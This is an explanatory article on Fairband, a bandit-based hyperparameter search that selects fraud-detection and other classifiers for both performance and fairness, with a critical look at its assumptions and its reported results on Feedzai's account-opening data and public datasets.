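# Fairband: Pedro Saleiro and colleagues on making models fairer through hyperparameter optimization

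## The paper and the problem it addresses

Fairband is a method for choosing among machine-learning models based on both how well they predict and how evenly their errors fall on different groups of people. Four researchers at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software to banks, developed it with a colleague at the University of Porto. The main account of it is Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2021), *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization*. The method changes only how a company searches through candidate models and picks one, and leaves the learning algorithms as they are. According to the abstract, Fairband improves fairness by an average of 111% compared with ordinary search, with a 6% loss of predictive performance.

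### Authors and publication history

André Cruz wrote a master's thesis at the University of Porto, *Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization* (2020). In October 2020 Cruz, Pedro Saleiro, Catarina Belém, Carlos Soares and Pedro Bizarro posted a preprint, *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization*, that introduced the name Fairband. They rewrote it under its present title and posted the new version on 23 March 2021. This version emphasizes the fraud application and presents two other search methods, adapted in the same way, alongside Fairband. A workshop on responsible AI at the 2021 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) accepted the work. The final version, a six-page paper, appeared later that year in the proceedings of the IEEE International Conference on Data Mining (ICDM).

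Cruz is the first author and Saleiro the second. Saleiro led Feedzai's research group on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. A 2019 speaker profile from PyCon DE, a German programming conference, describes the group as new. Before that, Saleiro earned a doctorate at Porto and worked at the University of Chicago on Aequitas, an open-source toolkit that compares a model's errors across groups. The 2020 Fairband preprint mentions Aequitas as a readily available way to compute fairness, and it cites a book chapter Saleiro co-wrote for the principle that the right fairness measure depends on the task. Cruz's thesis suggests that the algorithm is largely Cruz's work, developed in Saleiro's group.

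Feedzai announced Fairband as a product in March 2021, in *Feedzai Fairband* (2021), which quoted Bizarro, the chief science officer. Saleiro's remarks are about the broader trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Feedzai's *Why Responsible AI Should be Table Stakes in Financial Services*, a blog post under Saleiro's name, tells banks that they can have fairer models by giving up "a small fraction of fraud detection accuracy". In Feedzai's *Understanding FairGBM*, an interview about a later method from the same group, Saleiro warns that losing a few percentage points of accuracy in fraud detection can mean "severe monetary losses". Both can be true, but together they leave banks little accuracy to give up for fairness, since a sacrifice that looks small in a research paper may be large to a bank. Saleiro has since left Feedzai and co-founded the automation startup Opnova AI, according to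 the Portuguese trade agency Portugal Global.

### How a company picks one model from hundreds

A bank that opens accounts online receives some applications from fraudsters. To find them, it can use a model trained on past applications labeled "fraud" or "legitimate" to give each new application a risk score. The bank turns down applications that score above a threshold it sets.

During training, the learning algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to fit the data. Hyperparameters are the settings chosen before training starts, such as the type of model. A decision tree sorts applications by a series of yes-or-no conditions, and the maximum length of that series is a hyperparameter. So is the percentage of fraud in the training data. In Feedzai's dataset of some 500,000 applications, only one in a hundred was fraudulent, and a model trained on so few examples of fraud may learn little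 about it. A data scientist can therefore discard legitimate applications until fraud makes up 5%, 10% or 20% of the training set. Cruz and colleagues deliberately define hyperparameters this broadly because, they argue, bias can enter at any stage of building a model.

A configuration is one complete choice of hyperparameters, and training with it yields one model. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which configuration will suit a given bank's data, so data scientists train models with many configurations, score each model on past applications that they kept out of training, and keep the one with the best score. This search is called hyperparameter optimization, and it can easily involve hundreds of models. In the 2020 preprint, Cruz and colleagues describe a search that samples 143 configurations in one complete run and trains 206 models, because it trains the more promising configurations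 again on more data.

The fraud study scores models by recall, the share of actual fraud that a model catches. A model that flags everyone would have perfect recall, so the researchers set each model's threshold to wrongly flag about 5% of legitimate applicants before comparing recall. Models with the same recall can still differ in whom they wrongly flag. One may spread its mistakes evenly over young and old applicants, while another makes most of them on older applicants. A fairness-blind search, which considers only performance, has no basis for selecting the first model over the second.

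### Measuring fairness

A false positive in this setting is a genuine customer whom the bank refuses an account. The bank loses the customer's business, and the customer has to manage without the account or look for another bank. Even a low false positive rate affects many people. Of 10,000 applications with the mix in Feedzai's data, 100 are fraudulent and 9,900 are legitimate, so at a false positive rate of 5% the bank turns away 495 genuine customers.

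The harm also depends on who bears it. Feedzai's *Understanding AI Bias in Banking* (2020), another post under Saleiro's name, describes a hypothetical system that is three times as likely to decline legitimate card payments from poorer or minority neighbourhoods. Customers there may have no second card and few branches nearby, so a wrongly declined payment harms them more.

Predictive equality is the requirement that the false positive rate be the same in every group. To measure how close a model comes to it, the researchers divide the lowest group's rate by the highest group's:

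fairness score = lowest group false positive rate ÷ highest group false positive rate

If a model wrongly flags 3% of legitimate applicants in one age group and 6% in another, its fairness score is 3 ÷ 6, or 50%. A model with equal rates for both groups scores 100%.

The ratio does not reflect the general level of error. Rates of 30% and 60% also give 50%, although such a model would be useless to the bank and far worse for its customers. Fixing the overall false positive rate at 5% prevents this, but it also means that greater fairness redistributes wrongful refusals between groups without changing their total. Suppose the group with the 3% rate has 1,000 legitimate applicants and the group with the 6% rate has 2,000. The bank then turns away 30 people from the smaller group and 120 from the larger, which is 5% of all legitimate applicants. A perfectly fair model with the same overall rate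 would turn away 50 and 100, which is 20 more people in the smaller group and 20 fewer in the larger.

A large percentage gain in such a score partly reflects how low the starting score was. Since the score cannot exceed 100%, a model can only become 111% fairer than another if the other started below about 47%.

Predictive equality suits decisions that punish or exclude. When a positive prediction brings help, the more serious mistake is to overlook someone who qualifies, so the researchers use equal opportunity, which requires the model to find the same share of qualifying people in every group. This share is called the true positive rate. A model that finds 40% of the eligible women and 60% of the eligible men scores 67% on this criterion (40 ÷ 60). Other criteria exist, and *Understanding AI Bias in Banking* acknowledges that no definition of a fair decision is universally accepted. A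 model that looks fair on false positives may look unfair by another measure, and Fairband optimizes for whichever measure its user supplies.

When each model has two scores, there is usually no single best model. Suppose one model catches 70% of fraud with a fairness score of 40%, and another catches 66% with a score of 60%. Neither is better on both measures. A third model that catches 65% with a score of 55% is worse than the second on both, so there is no reason to use it. Removing every model like this leaves the Pareto frontier. Among the models on the frontier, a company can gain fairness only by giving up performance, or the reverse.

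### Two models trained on census data

The 2020 preprint begins its case for Fairband with an example from Adult, a public dataset drawn from the 1994 US census that fairness researchers often use. Cruz and colleagues imagined a welfare programme for people who earn less than $50,000 a year, with a model that decides who is eligible. They set the threshold so that the model would select half of the people who qualify. They measured performance by precision, the share of selected people who actually earn less than $50,000, and fairness by equal opportunity between men and women.

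Saleiro and colleagues trained thousands of models, each with a different configuration, and plotted performance against fairness. A search that ignores fairness aims for the model with the highest performance, which they labelled A. Another model, B, performed 0.8% worse and was 44.8% fairer.

In the preprint's later experiments, fairness-blind searches on Adult ended, on average, with a fairness score of about 55% and a precision above 99%. If model A had those scores and the gain is relative, model B's fairness score would be about 80%. With as many eligible women as men, a programme using A would reach roughly 35% of one sex and 65% of the other, while one using B would reach roughly 44% and 56%. With B, the programme would select less than one additional ineligible person in every hundred people selected.

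Across the whole plot, models with higher performance were generally less fair, so searching for performance alone tends to lead to unfair models, even if no one intends it. But fairness scores varied widely at any given level of performance, even among the best-performing tenth of models. Fairband's argument depends on this spread, because if models with equal performance were also about equally fair, choosing differently among them would not make the result fairer.

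The example is limited evidence. The researchers picked B from a finished plot of thousands of models, which shows that such models exist but not whether a search on an ordinary budget would find them. The task is also easy by the standard of fraud detection. When precision is already close to 100%, many models perform nearly as well as the best, so a company can choose a fairer one among them. A company whose fraud model misses a third of all fraud doesn't have that freedom.

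### The case for acting at model selection

Researchers had proposed many ways of reducing bias before Fairband, but few companies used them. *Feedzai Fairband* attributes this partly to data scientists' beliefs that a fairer model must be much less accurate, that any bias comes from the data and is therefore beyond their control, and that the extra work would be slow and expensive. Cruz and colleagues add that the methods are awkward to use. They divide the methods into three families by the stage at which each intervenes.

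Preprocessing changes the data before training, for example by recoding it so that it no longer reveals which group a person belongs to. But the later choice of model and settings can bring disparities back, so preprocessing does not ensure that the final model is fair.

In-processing changes the training itself, either by limiting how unfair the model's predictions can be or by penalizing unfair predictions. This acts directly on the model that the company will use, but each method works only with certain kinds of model and certain definitions of fairness. At the time, many of the strongest learning algorithms had no such method, so a company using one of them would have had to replace it to use in-processing.

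Postprocessing adjusts a trained model's decisions without changing the model, usually by setting a different threshold for each group. It works with any model that produces a score. Its practical drawback, stressed in the abstract of the 2021 paper, is that the bank must know each applicant's group when it makes a decision and treat applicants differently because of it. Cruz and colleagues make a more theoretical objection in the 2020 preprint. Relying on a 2017 paper by Blake Woodworth and others, they argue that correcting a biased model afterwards is inherently worse than learning a better one from the start. The preprint's own experiments don't test this claim because they include no postprocessing method.

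Every project already includes model selection. Data scientists compute each candidate's predictions to measure its performance, and a fairness score needs only those predictions and a record of each person's group, so adding one takes almost no extra work. Because selection uses only the performance and fairness scores, it works with any type of model and any fairness measure that yields a number. The chosen model is then deployed like any other, with one threshold for everybody. Fairband makes the search efficient by trying many configurations on small samples of the data and dropping the weak ones early.

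With Fairband, a bank no longer needs the sensitive attribute when it decides on an application, but it does need it for the past applications on which it compares models. This is seldom a problem for age but often is for race, and a bank that has never recorded its applicants' race cannot select models for fairness between races. Ignoring race would not be safe either, because, as *Understanding AI Bias in Banking* points out, a model can infer it from postcode, education or income.

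Selection also cannot produce a model better than the best candidate. Cruz and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that Fairband depends on the trade-offs that the configurations it searches can reach. If all of them are unfair, the search will return the least bad. Fairband therefore offers no stronger guarantee of fairness than preprocessing does, though the company at least knows how fair the final model is. For the same reason, the researchers present Fairband as a companion to the older methods. A data scientist can add a bias-reducing training algorithm to the search as another type of model, and it will be selected only if it offers a better combination of fairness and performance than the ordinary ones.

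Earlier in 2020, Valerio Perrone and colleagues had already proposed searching hyperparameters for the best-performing model that satisfies a fixed fairness requirement. Cruz and colleagues object that this forces a company to set its requirement before it knows how much performance it would lose at each level of fairness, and that the requirement may prove unattainable. They would rather show the people responsible for the system a range of models and let them decide how much performance to give up.

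## How Fairband searches and what it assumes

Fairband modifies Hyperband, an existing search method that determines how many configurations to try and how much training data each gets. Fairband keeps that procedure but ranks models by a mixture of performance and fairness instead of performance alone.

### Successive Halving

Training a model on all the data is slow, so a search that trains every candidate fully can try only a few. Successive Halving, the procedure inside Hyperband, trains many candidates on a little data, drops the worst and trains the rest on more. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, brought it to hyperparameter search from research on "multi-armed bandits". In the bandit problem, a gambler with a limited number of plays tries to find the slot machine that pays best. In hyperparameter search, each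 candidate configuration is a machine, and each play is some additional training.

The original procedure drops half of the candidates in each round. Cruz and colleagues drop about two-thirds and triple the training data for the rest. One series of such rounds is a bracket, and their first bracket runs as follows:

1. Draw 81 configurations at random. For each, pick one of five types of model with equal probability, then that type's settings and, for the fraud data, the percentage of fraud in the training set.
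2. Train all 81 on 1.2% of the training data.
3. Score each model on the validation set, a separate set of past applications.
4. Keep the best 27 and train them on 3.7% of the training data.
5. Continue with the best 9 on 11.1%, the best 3 on 33.3% and the last one on 100%.

The larger slices of data include the smaller ones, and every slice has the same proportion of fraud as the whole. Each round takes the same amount of computation, because the slice triples in size as the number of configurations falls to a third. Training 81 models on 1.2% of the data takes about as much computation as training one model on all of it, so the five rounds together take as much as a search that trains only five configurations on all the data.

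### Why there are five brackets

With a fixed budget, a search can try many configurations on little data or a few on a lot. If good configurations stand out early, it is better to start with many. If they stand out only after more training, the early rounds will eliminate some of the best. Nobody knows beforehand which case applies, so Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, proposed running several brackets that start from different points. With the settings in the Fairband experiments, these are the five:

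| Bracket | Data in the first round | Configurations in each round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 81, 27, 9, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 3.7% | 34, 11, 3, 1 |
| 3 | 11.1% | 15, 5, 1 |
| 4 | 33.3% | 8, 2 |
| 5 | 100% | 5 |

There are five brackets because the researchers set the smallest slice at 1% of the training data and triple the slice each round. Four triplings take a slice from about 1.2% to 100% of the data. Five would have to start from about 0.4%, which is below the minimum, so a bracket can have from zero to four triplings.

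The fifth bracket is ordinary random search, which protects against cases where early results are misleading. Li and colleagues tested the brackets separately on a neural network that recognizes handwritten digits. The second most aggressive bracket did best, and Hyperband as a whole did nearly as well. Running all five brackets takes roughly five times as much work as running one.

In the Fairband experiments, a complete Hyperband run tries 143 configurations and uses about as much compute as 24 full training runs. That is six times as many configurations as a random search tries with the same budget, but Hyperband trains only ten of its configurations on the full training set.

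### Adding fairness to the score

To rank models by both measures, Cruz and colleagues combine them in a weighted sum:

g = alpha × performance + (1 − alpha) × fairness

Both measures and alpha range from 0 to 1. Fairness has no weight when alpha is 1, which makes Fairband identical to Hyperband, and it is the only thing that counts when alpha is 0. If one model catches 70% of fraud with a fairness score of 40%, and another catches 66% with a score of 60%, their combined scores at an alpha of 0.5 are 0.55 and 0.63. The first model scores higher only if alpha is above 0.83.

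Fairband uses the combined score both to eliminate configurations after each round and to pick the final model. The researchers also adapted two other search methods to use this score. One of them, FairRS, is a random search that trains every configuration fully and uses the score only to pick the final model.

FairTPE builds on the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator (TPE), which learns from earlier trials. As *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) explains, TPE divides the configurations it has tried into a better group, for example the best 15%, and a worse group. It estimates how common each hyperparameter value is in each group, then tries values that are common in the better group and rare in the worse one. In FairTPE the combined score decides which configurations belong to the better group, so the search moves toward settings that have produced fair and accurate models.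 Fairband draws its configurations at random, but it can try many more of them.

### How FB-auto sets alpha

A user may not know what alpha to choose, and a fixed value steers the whole search toward one part of the Pareto frontier. FB-auto instead recalculates alpha in every round from the difference between the models' mean fairness and their mean performance:

δ = mean fairness − mean performance

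If δ is negative, the current models tend to perform well but unfairly, so alpha should fall to give fairness more weight. If δ is positive, alpha should rise. The researchers make alpha change in proportion to δ, so that alpha = k × δ + c for some positive slope k and constant c. They set both to 0.5, which gives the rule:

alpha = 0.5 × (mean fairness − mean performance) + 0.5

Values of k and c other than 0.5 can also keep alpha between 0 and 1 when δ lies between −1 and 1, although Cruz and colleagues call 0.5 and 0.5 the "only feasible values". At the extremes of δ, alpha equals c − k and c + k, so the bounds require only that c − k be at least 0 and c + k at most 1. For example, a slope k of 0.2 with a constant c of 0.5 keeps alpha between 0.3 and 0.7. Only k = 0.5 and c = 0.5 let alpha use its whole range, because that requires c − k to be exactly 0 and c + k exactly 1.

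The slope can change which model survives. Suppose that the models in a round have a mean fairness of 0.60 and a mean recall of 0.30. Then δ is 0.30 and alpha is 0.65. Model A has a recall of 0.40 and a fairness score of 0.50, while model B has 0.30 and 0.65:

- With FB-auto's alpha of 0.65, A scores 0.435 and B scores 0.4225, so A wins.
- With a fixed alpha of 0.5, A scores 0.45 and B scores 0.475, so B wins.
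- With a slope of 0.2, alpha would be 0.56, and B would win again.

In early rounds, models trained on little data catch little fraud, so mean recall is low and alpha tends to be high. As the slices grow, recall rises and alpha falls. FB-auto therefore emphasizes performance early in a bracket and shifts toward fairness later. Scores from rounds with different alphas are not comparable, so the final choice needs a single alpha, which FB-auto calculates from the mean fairness and performance of all configurations in the search. When alpha is fixed, the search and the final choice use the same value.

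The researchers justify the rule partly by the different ranges of the two measures. They argue that if fairness scores run from 0 to 0.9 but performance only from 0 to 0.3, a given increase in performance is a larger relative gain and should count for more. But the mean is a poor guide to the range. If every model had a precision between 97% and 99%, while fairness scores ran from 30% to 90%, differences in fairness would decide almost every comparison even at equal weights. With a mean precision of 98% and a mean fairness of 60%, FB-auto would set alpha to 0.31, giving fairness even more weight.

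### Whether early rankings last

Fairband assumes that if one model offers a better combination of fairness and performance than another after a little training, it will probably still do so after more. This assumption is less secure on Feedzai's fraud dataset, which contains only about 5,000 frauds, and fewer remain for training once the researchers have set aside data for validation and testing. A 1.2% slice of the training data therefore holds about 60 frauds at most. A configuration that raises the share of fraud to 20% learns from those 60 frauds and about 240 legitimate applications. Fairband drops 54 of the first 81 configurations based on models trained on slices this small. It still measures those models properly, because it cuts only the training data and scores every model on the same full validation set.

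Jamieson and Talwalkar showed that two partly trained models are certain to be in their final order once each model's error differs from its final value by less than half the gap between the two final errors. In practice nobody knows how quickly the errors settle, so an early result cannot prove that a configuration is or isn't the best. Comparisons need more data when the models' final errors are close, as they often are among the leading candidates in any search.

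More recent evidence suggests that how steadily error falls with more data depends heavily on the type of model. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) traced the error rates of two dozen learning algorithms on 72 public datasets as the training set grew. About 14% of the curves were irregular, meaning that the error rose at some point despite the additional data, or that the improvement did not slow down steadily. Among the five types of model in Fairband's search, the rate was 1.5% for decision trees, 1.9% for gradient boosting (the family that includes Fairband's LightGBM models), 3.0% for random forests, 5.3% for logistic regression and 27.9% for neural networks.

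Yan and colleagues then ran Successive Halving on two groups of five algorithms, with the training set growing from round to round as in Fairband. The procedure almost always picked the best algorithm or the runner-up when the algorithms' curves rarely crossed, but did so less often when they crossed frequently. These results are encouraging for a search dominated by tree-based models. However, even regular curves can cross, and the study didn't cover fairness or different hyperparameters for the same algorithm.

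A badly trained model can look fair. A model that flags 5% of applicants at random has about the same false positive rate in every group, so its fairness score is close to 100%, although it catches only 5% of fraud. At an alpha of 0.5, its combined score is 0.525, the same as that of a model that catches 65% of fraud with a fairness score of 40%. In the 2020 preprint's fraud experiment, fairness fell sharply and recall rose during the first bracket, which is consistent with some of the early fairness coming from weak models.

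FB-auto offers some protection here. In a round with a mean fairness of 0.80 and a mean recall of 0.20, it would set alpha to 0.80, and the random model would lose with a score of 0.24 against 0.60. A fixed alpha of 0.5 makes no such correction. The algorithm in the preprint returns the configuration with the highest score in any round. Hyperband does the same, which is usually harmless because performance tends to improve with more data. But if fairness tends to decline with more data, a configuration can win because of a model trained on only a fraction of the data.

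Cruz and colleagues report that the share of models on the Pareto frontier rose steadily from round to round, which they take as evidence that the search works. This evidence is weaker than it appears because later models have more training data, so more of them would probably reach the frontier even if Fairband eliminated configurations at random. A proper test would train the discarded configurations on the full data and count how many good ones the early rounds had lost. The researchers have published every iteration of their searches, so others can check whether the surviving configurations kept their ranking, but not how the discarded ones would have done.

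### Models that no alpha selects

Even with perfect information about every model, a weighted sum cannot select every model on the Pareto frontier. Consider three models:

| Model | Recall | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Y | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Z | 0.40 | 0.80 |

None of them is better than another on both measures, so all three are on the frontier. Y scores at least as high as X only if alpha is 0.60 or less, and at least as high as Z only if alpha is about 0.64 or more. No alpha meets both conditions, so Y is never chosen, even though a bank might well prefer it to either extreme. As alpha rises, the choice switches directly from Z to X at 0.625.

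On a graph of recall against fairness, Y lies slightly inside the straight line from X to Z. At a recall of 0.60, the fairness score on that line is about 0.47, while Y's is 0.45. A weighted sum can reach every model on a convex frontier, meaning one that bulges outward everywhere. Where the frontier bends inward, the sum is higher towards the extremes, so *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), a textbook, calls weighted sums problematic when the shape of the frontier is unknown. A search over separate configurations produces a finite set of models, so even a frontier that bulges outward overall can have small dents.

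Cruz and colleagues reply that the frontiers they observed were "most often convex". In *Multi-objective Asynchronous Successive Halving*, Schmucker, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on the Adult census data and found a concave frontier between error rate and fairness, which they gave as the reason that weighted sums did poorly. The two findings are compatible, because Schmucker and colleagues used a different fairness measure, the difference between the proportions of men and women whom a model selects. But a company that changes its fairness measure, as Fairband allows, may also change the shape of its frontier.

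The damage to the search itself is probably limited. Fairband keeps the best third of the configurations in most rounds, so a model like Y can stay in the search for some time without having the top score. At an alpha of 0.5, Y has the second-highest score of the three. It is most likely to be dropped in the last elimination and in the automatic final choice, where only one model is selected.

### What a point of fairness is worth

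Setting alpha to 0.5 gives one percentage point of recall the same value as one point of the fairness score, although the two measure different things. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications, 100 of them fraudulent, so that one point of recall is one more fraud caught. Suppose also that a third of the 9,900 legitimate applicants belong to the group with the lower false positive rate, and that the bank wrongly turns away 5% of legitimate applicants overall. Raising the fairness score from 50% to 100% would then shift 66 wrongful refusals from the larger group to the smaller one, or about 1.3 per point. At an alpha of 0.5, catching one more fraudster is therefore worth about as much as moving one wrongful refusal from one group to the other. A bank may find that reasonable, but no one can prove from statistics or the data that it is.

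The exchange rate also depends on how the fairness score is calculated. If the score were 100% minus the difference between the groups' false positive rates, a model with rates of 3% and 6% would get 97% instead of 50%. Most models would then have similarly high fairness scores, so recall would decide nearly every comparison. Schmucker and colleagues cite this sensitivity to scale as one reason they abandoned weighted sums.

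FB-auto still involves a judgement about how to weigh recall against fairness. In the example above, its alpha of 0.65 makes a point of recall count as much as 1.86 points of fairness, because the other models in that round happened to have low recall. If a data scientist widened the search to include many more weak models, mean recall would fall further and alpha would rise, so the preference between A and B would depend on models that nobody intends to use.

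Cruz and colleagues leave this judgement to the people responsible for the system, who can set alpha or pick from the whole frontier after the search. Picking from the frontier also solves the problem of model Y, since anyone looking at a plot can choose it. But alpha has already influenced which models are on the plot, because it helped decide which configurations got more data. One complete run also leaves only ten fully trained models to choose from. A company that wants a wider choice may have to repeat the search with several values of alpha, or take promising configurations that the search dropped early and train them on all the data.

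## The authors' experiments on fraud and public data

### The fraud data

Cruz and colleagues ran their main experiment on Feedzai's data on account applications that a bank received over six months. They measured fairness between age groups.

Banks usually demand the 5% cap on false positives because wrongly flagged customers may take their business elsewhere, according to *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022), another study of account-opening fraud. The 2022 study uses the same fairness measure, which it calls "by no means perfect" but appropriate when a positive prediction punishes someone.

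Age is a hard test because fraud is not equally common among all reported ages. Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*, explain that fraudsters tend to pose as older people, whose credit lines are larger. They use a known identity to show how this affects honest applicants. Within any group:

false positive rate = [fraud rate ÷ (1 − fraud rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × recall

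Precision is the share of flagged applications that are fraudulent. Suppose 2% of applications in the older group are fraudulent and 1% in the younger group. In both groups, the model catches 60% of fraud and its precision is one in six. It wrongly flags 6.1% of legitimate older applicants and 3.0% of legitimate younger ones, which gives it a fairness score of just under 50%. To equalize these rates, a model must either flag older applicants with higher precision or catch a smaller share of the fraud committed in their names.

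Pombal and colleagues also added artificial groups to real application data and made fraud four times as common in one group as in the other. Every type of model they tried produced more false positives for the group with more fraud. A search that ignores fairness will therefore tend to produce unfair models on such data, whichever learning algorithm it uses.

To protect client privacy, Feedzai does not share the applications, so outsiders cannot repeat the searches. Its researchers later published artificial data that imitate the applications, according to *Fairness-Aware Data Valuation for Supervised Learning* (2023).

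### Results of the seven searches

The researchers compared three fairness-blind searches with four that took fairness into account. Each method had 15 runs and chose from the same five types of model. Each run had a budget of 2,400 units, enough for 24 full training runs. The searches compared models on the validation set, and the researchers then measured the chosen model on a separate test set. The average test results were:

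| Search method | Considers fairness | Recall | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | No | 68.1% | 45.0% |
| TPE | No | 68.5% | 33.7% |
| Hyperband | No | 68.4% | 35.2% |
| FairRS | Yes | 62.6% | 68.6% |
| FairTPE | Yes | 59.2% | 80.0% |
| Fairband, alpha 0.5 | Yes | 52.6% | 81.3% |
| FB-auto | Yes | 64.0% | 74.2% |

The three fairness-blind searches found models with almost the same recall, but their fairness scores differed by up to 11 points. The researchers also plotted some 10,000 configurations and found that fairness varied widely among models with similar recall. They had found the same kind of spread on the Adult census data, but this task was harder and more realistic.

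All four fairness-aware searches produced much fairer models but lost recall compared with Hyperband. The loss ranged from 4.4 percentage points for FB-auto to 15.8 for Fairband with a fixed alpha of 0.5, whose model would have caught barely half of all fraud.

### What "111% fairer" means

The figures in the abstract compare FB-auto with Hyperband. With FB-auto, the bank's fairness score rose 39.0 percentage points, from 35.2% to 74.2%, a relative increase of 111%. Recall fell 4.4 points, from 68.4% to 64.0%, a relative decrease of 6%.

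A score of 35.2% means that a legitimate applicant in the worse-off age group is almost three times as likely to be refused as one in the other group. Raising the score to 74.2% narrows the gap considerably, but the applicant is still about a third more likely to be refused.

For the bank, missed fraud is a more natural measure than recall. The share of fraud missed rises from 31.6% to 36.0%, an increase of about 14%. With roughly 83,000 applications a month, 1% of them fraudulent, that is about 37 more fraudulent accounts a month. *Turning the Tables* (2022), the paper that introduced the artificial data, says that a few percentage points of lost performance often mean millions in fraud losses.

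Cruz and colleagues estimate that the bank would approve 411 more legitimate older applicants every month. That is about a tenth of the roughly 4,100 people a bank of this size wrongly refuses each month at the 5% cap. But if both models are at the cap, the total number of wrongful refusals stays the same, so about 411 more legitimate younger applicants would be refused instead.

The effect on each group depends on its size. If 9% of legitimate applicants were in the older group, for example, the two fairness scores would imply these false positive rates:

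| | Older applicants | Younger applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperband | 12.2% | 4.3% |
| FB-auto | 6.5% | 4.8% |

With these numbers, about 420 wrongful refusals would move from the older group to the younger one, close to the researchers' estimate. An older applicant's risk of wrongful refusal would nearly halve, while a younger applicant's would rise by half a percentage point. Many people would think that a fair exchange, though more fraud would also go undetected.

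### How much the bandit search adds

FairRS differs from ordinary random search only in how it picks the final model. This difference alone raised the fairness score from 45.0% to 68.6%, but lowered recall by 5.5 points.

FB-auto is 39.0 points fairer than Hyperband and FairRS is 33.4 points fairer, so most of the improvement in fairness is available without Fairband's search procedure. FB-auto still improves on FairRS in both measures, by 5.6 points of fairness and 1.4 points of recall, but that fairness gain is a small part of the 111% increase over Hyperband.

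The size of FB-auto's improvement also depends on the baseline. Ordinary random search found models almost 10 points fairer than Hyperband's, with recall only 0.3 points lower. FB-auto is 65% fairer than random search for the same 6% loss of recall, and 120% fairer than TPE.

It is also unclear whether FB-auto's advantage comes from the bandit search or from its automatic alpha. Fairband with a fixed alpha of 0.5 was 12.7 points fairer than FairRS, but its recall was 10 points lower, so neither is better on both measures. At that alpha, Fairband looks for the model with the highest simple average of recall and fairness. Yet its models scored 67.0% on that average in the test data, compared with 69.1% for FB-auto and 69.6% for FairTPE. This may be because a fixed alpha favours weak models that look fair after a little training, but the averages alone are not enough to confirm this.

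It would have been useful to run ordinary Hyperband and apply the combined score only to the final choice. This would show whether fairness needs to guide the search, or whether the company can search for performance as usual and consider fairness only when choosing among the resulting models.

The clearest evidence for the bandit search is its speed. In the 2020 preprint, Cruz and colleagues tracked the best model found so far as each search used up its budget. Fairband found fair models early, before random search with the fairer selection rule did. With the full budget, FB-auto was still significantly fairer, with no significant difference in performance. A company that can do only a few training runs would therefore benefit most.

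### How the fraud results changed between versions

The preprint also reports a fraud experiment with 15 runs per method and the same budget. Its main comparison is less favourable: FB-auto was 71% fairer than Hyperband, with a 9% loss of recall. The test results for the five methods that appear in both versions are as follows, with recall first and fairness second:

| Search method | 2020 | 2021 |
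|---|---|---|
| Random search | 67.4% / 40.4% | 68.1% / 45.0% |
| Random search, fairer selection (FairRS) | 63.8% / 66.6% | 62.6% / 68.6% |
| Hyperband | 69.0% / 43.9% | 68.4% / 35.2% |
| Fairband, alpha 0.5 | 62.1% / 72.9% | 52.6% / 81.3% |
| FB-auto | 62.6% / 74.9% | 64.0% / 74.2% |

FB-auto's fairness fell slightly between the two versions. Its relative gain over Hyperband grew from 71% to 111% because Hyperband's fairness dropped from 43.9% to 35.2%. If Hyperband had kept its earlier score, the 2021 model would have been 69% fairer. The loss of recall shrank because FB-auto's recall rose by 1.4 points and Hyperband's fell slightly.

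Cruz and colleagues do not explain the change in the project's online repository. The absolute scores are a better guide than the percentage. In both versions, FB-auto reaches a fairness score of about 75% while catching about 63% of fraud.

The baselines also changed order, with Hyperband fairer than random search in 2020 and less fair in 2021. Neither method optimizes for fairness, so a company can't assume that switching from one ordinary search to another will make its models fairer.

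### Results on public data

The researchers also ran experiments on three public datasets, and the 2021 version gives the results in an appendix. Adult is the census dataset with the imagined welfare programme for people on low incomes. Donors Choose contains funding proposals from American schools. The model selects 1,000 projects at risk of not getting enough money so that they can receive help, and fairness means finding the same share of at-risk projects across schools with different levels of poverty. COMPAS contains criminal records, and the model predicts who will reoffend. Fairness means equal false positive rates across races, and the researchers set the overall rate at 2% to limit the number of people unjustly jailed.

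The performance measure on all three is precision. In the preprint, Cruz and colleagues report these average test results, with precision first and fairness second:

| Dataset | Hyperband | Random search, fairer selection | FB-auto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors Choose | 53.4% / 34.7% | 50.4% / 82.2% | 50.0% / 87.3% |
| Adult | 99.4% / 53.3% | 90.5% / 83.4% | 90.1% / 93.9% |
| COMPAS | 82.6% / 24.1% | 74.8% / 40.7% | 79.2% / 41.6% |

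Averaged over these datasets and the fraud data, FB-auto was 92.9% fairer than Hyperband and performed 7.3% worse. The best trade-off was on Donors Choose, where fairness rose by 52.6 points and precision fell by 3.4 points. Here too, random search with the fairer selection rule achieved most of the benefit.

The Adult result is less encouraging than the example that opens the preprint, in which a model was 44.8% fairer with only 0.8% less precision. FB-auto's models were 76% fairer but lost 9.3 points of precision. With Hyperband's models, about 6 in every 1,000 people selected for the programme would earn too much to qualify, and with FB-auto's about 99 would. Adult did have models that improved fairness with almost no loss of precision, but the automatic rule chose even fairer ones with much lower precision. A user who cared more about precision would have to set a higher alpha or pick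 a model by hand.

Fairband with a fixed alpha of 0.5 did worse on Adult. On the validation data, its models had a precision of 91.9% and a fairness score of 94.2%, but on the test data these fell to 79.7% and 79.0%. FB-auto's scores fell by less than two points.

The gap was much wider on COMPAS, where FB-auto's fairness score was 97.0% on the validation data and 41.6% on the test data. The researchers attribute this to the strict 2% target and the size of the dataset, which is about a hundredth that of the fraud data. Under these conditions, a few people can change the score a lot. For example, if two racial groups each contain 250 people who did not reoffend, a model with a 2% false positive rate wrongly flags ten people in all. If five are in each group, the fairness score is 100%, but if three are in one and seven in the other, it is 43%.

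Searching through many models makes the problem worse. A search that tries 143 configurations and rewards high fairness scores will probably find some that score well partly by luck. FB-auto was 19.8 points fairer than random search with the same emphasis on fairness on the validation data, but only 0.9 points fairer on the test data. FB-auto was still much fairer than Hyperband on COMPAS, but a company that relied on the validation score would have thought its model was almost perfectly fair.

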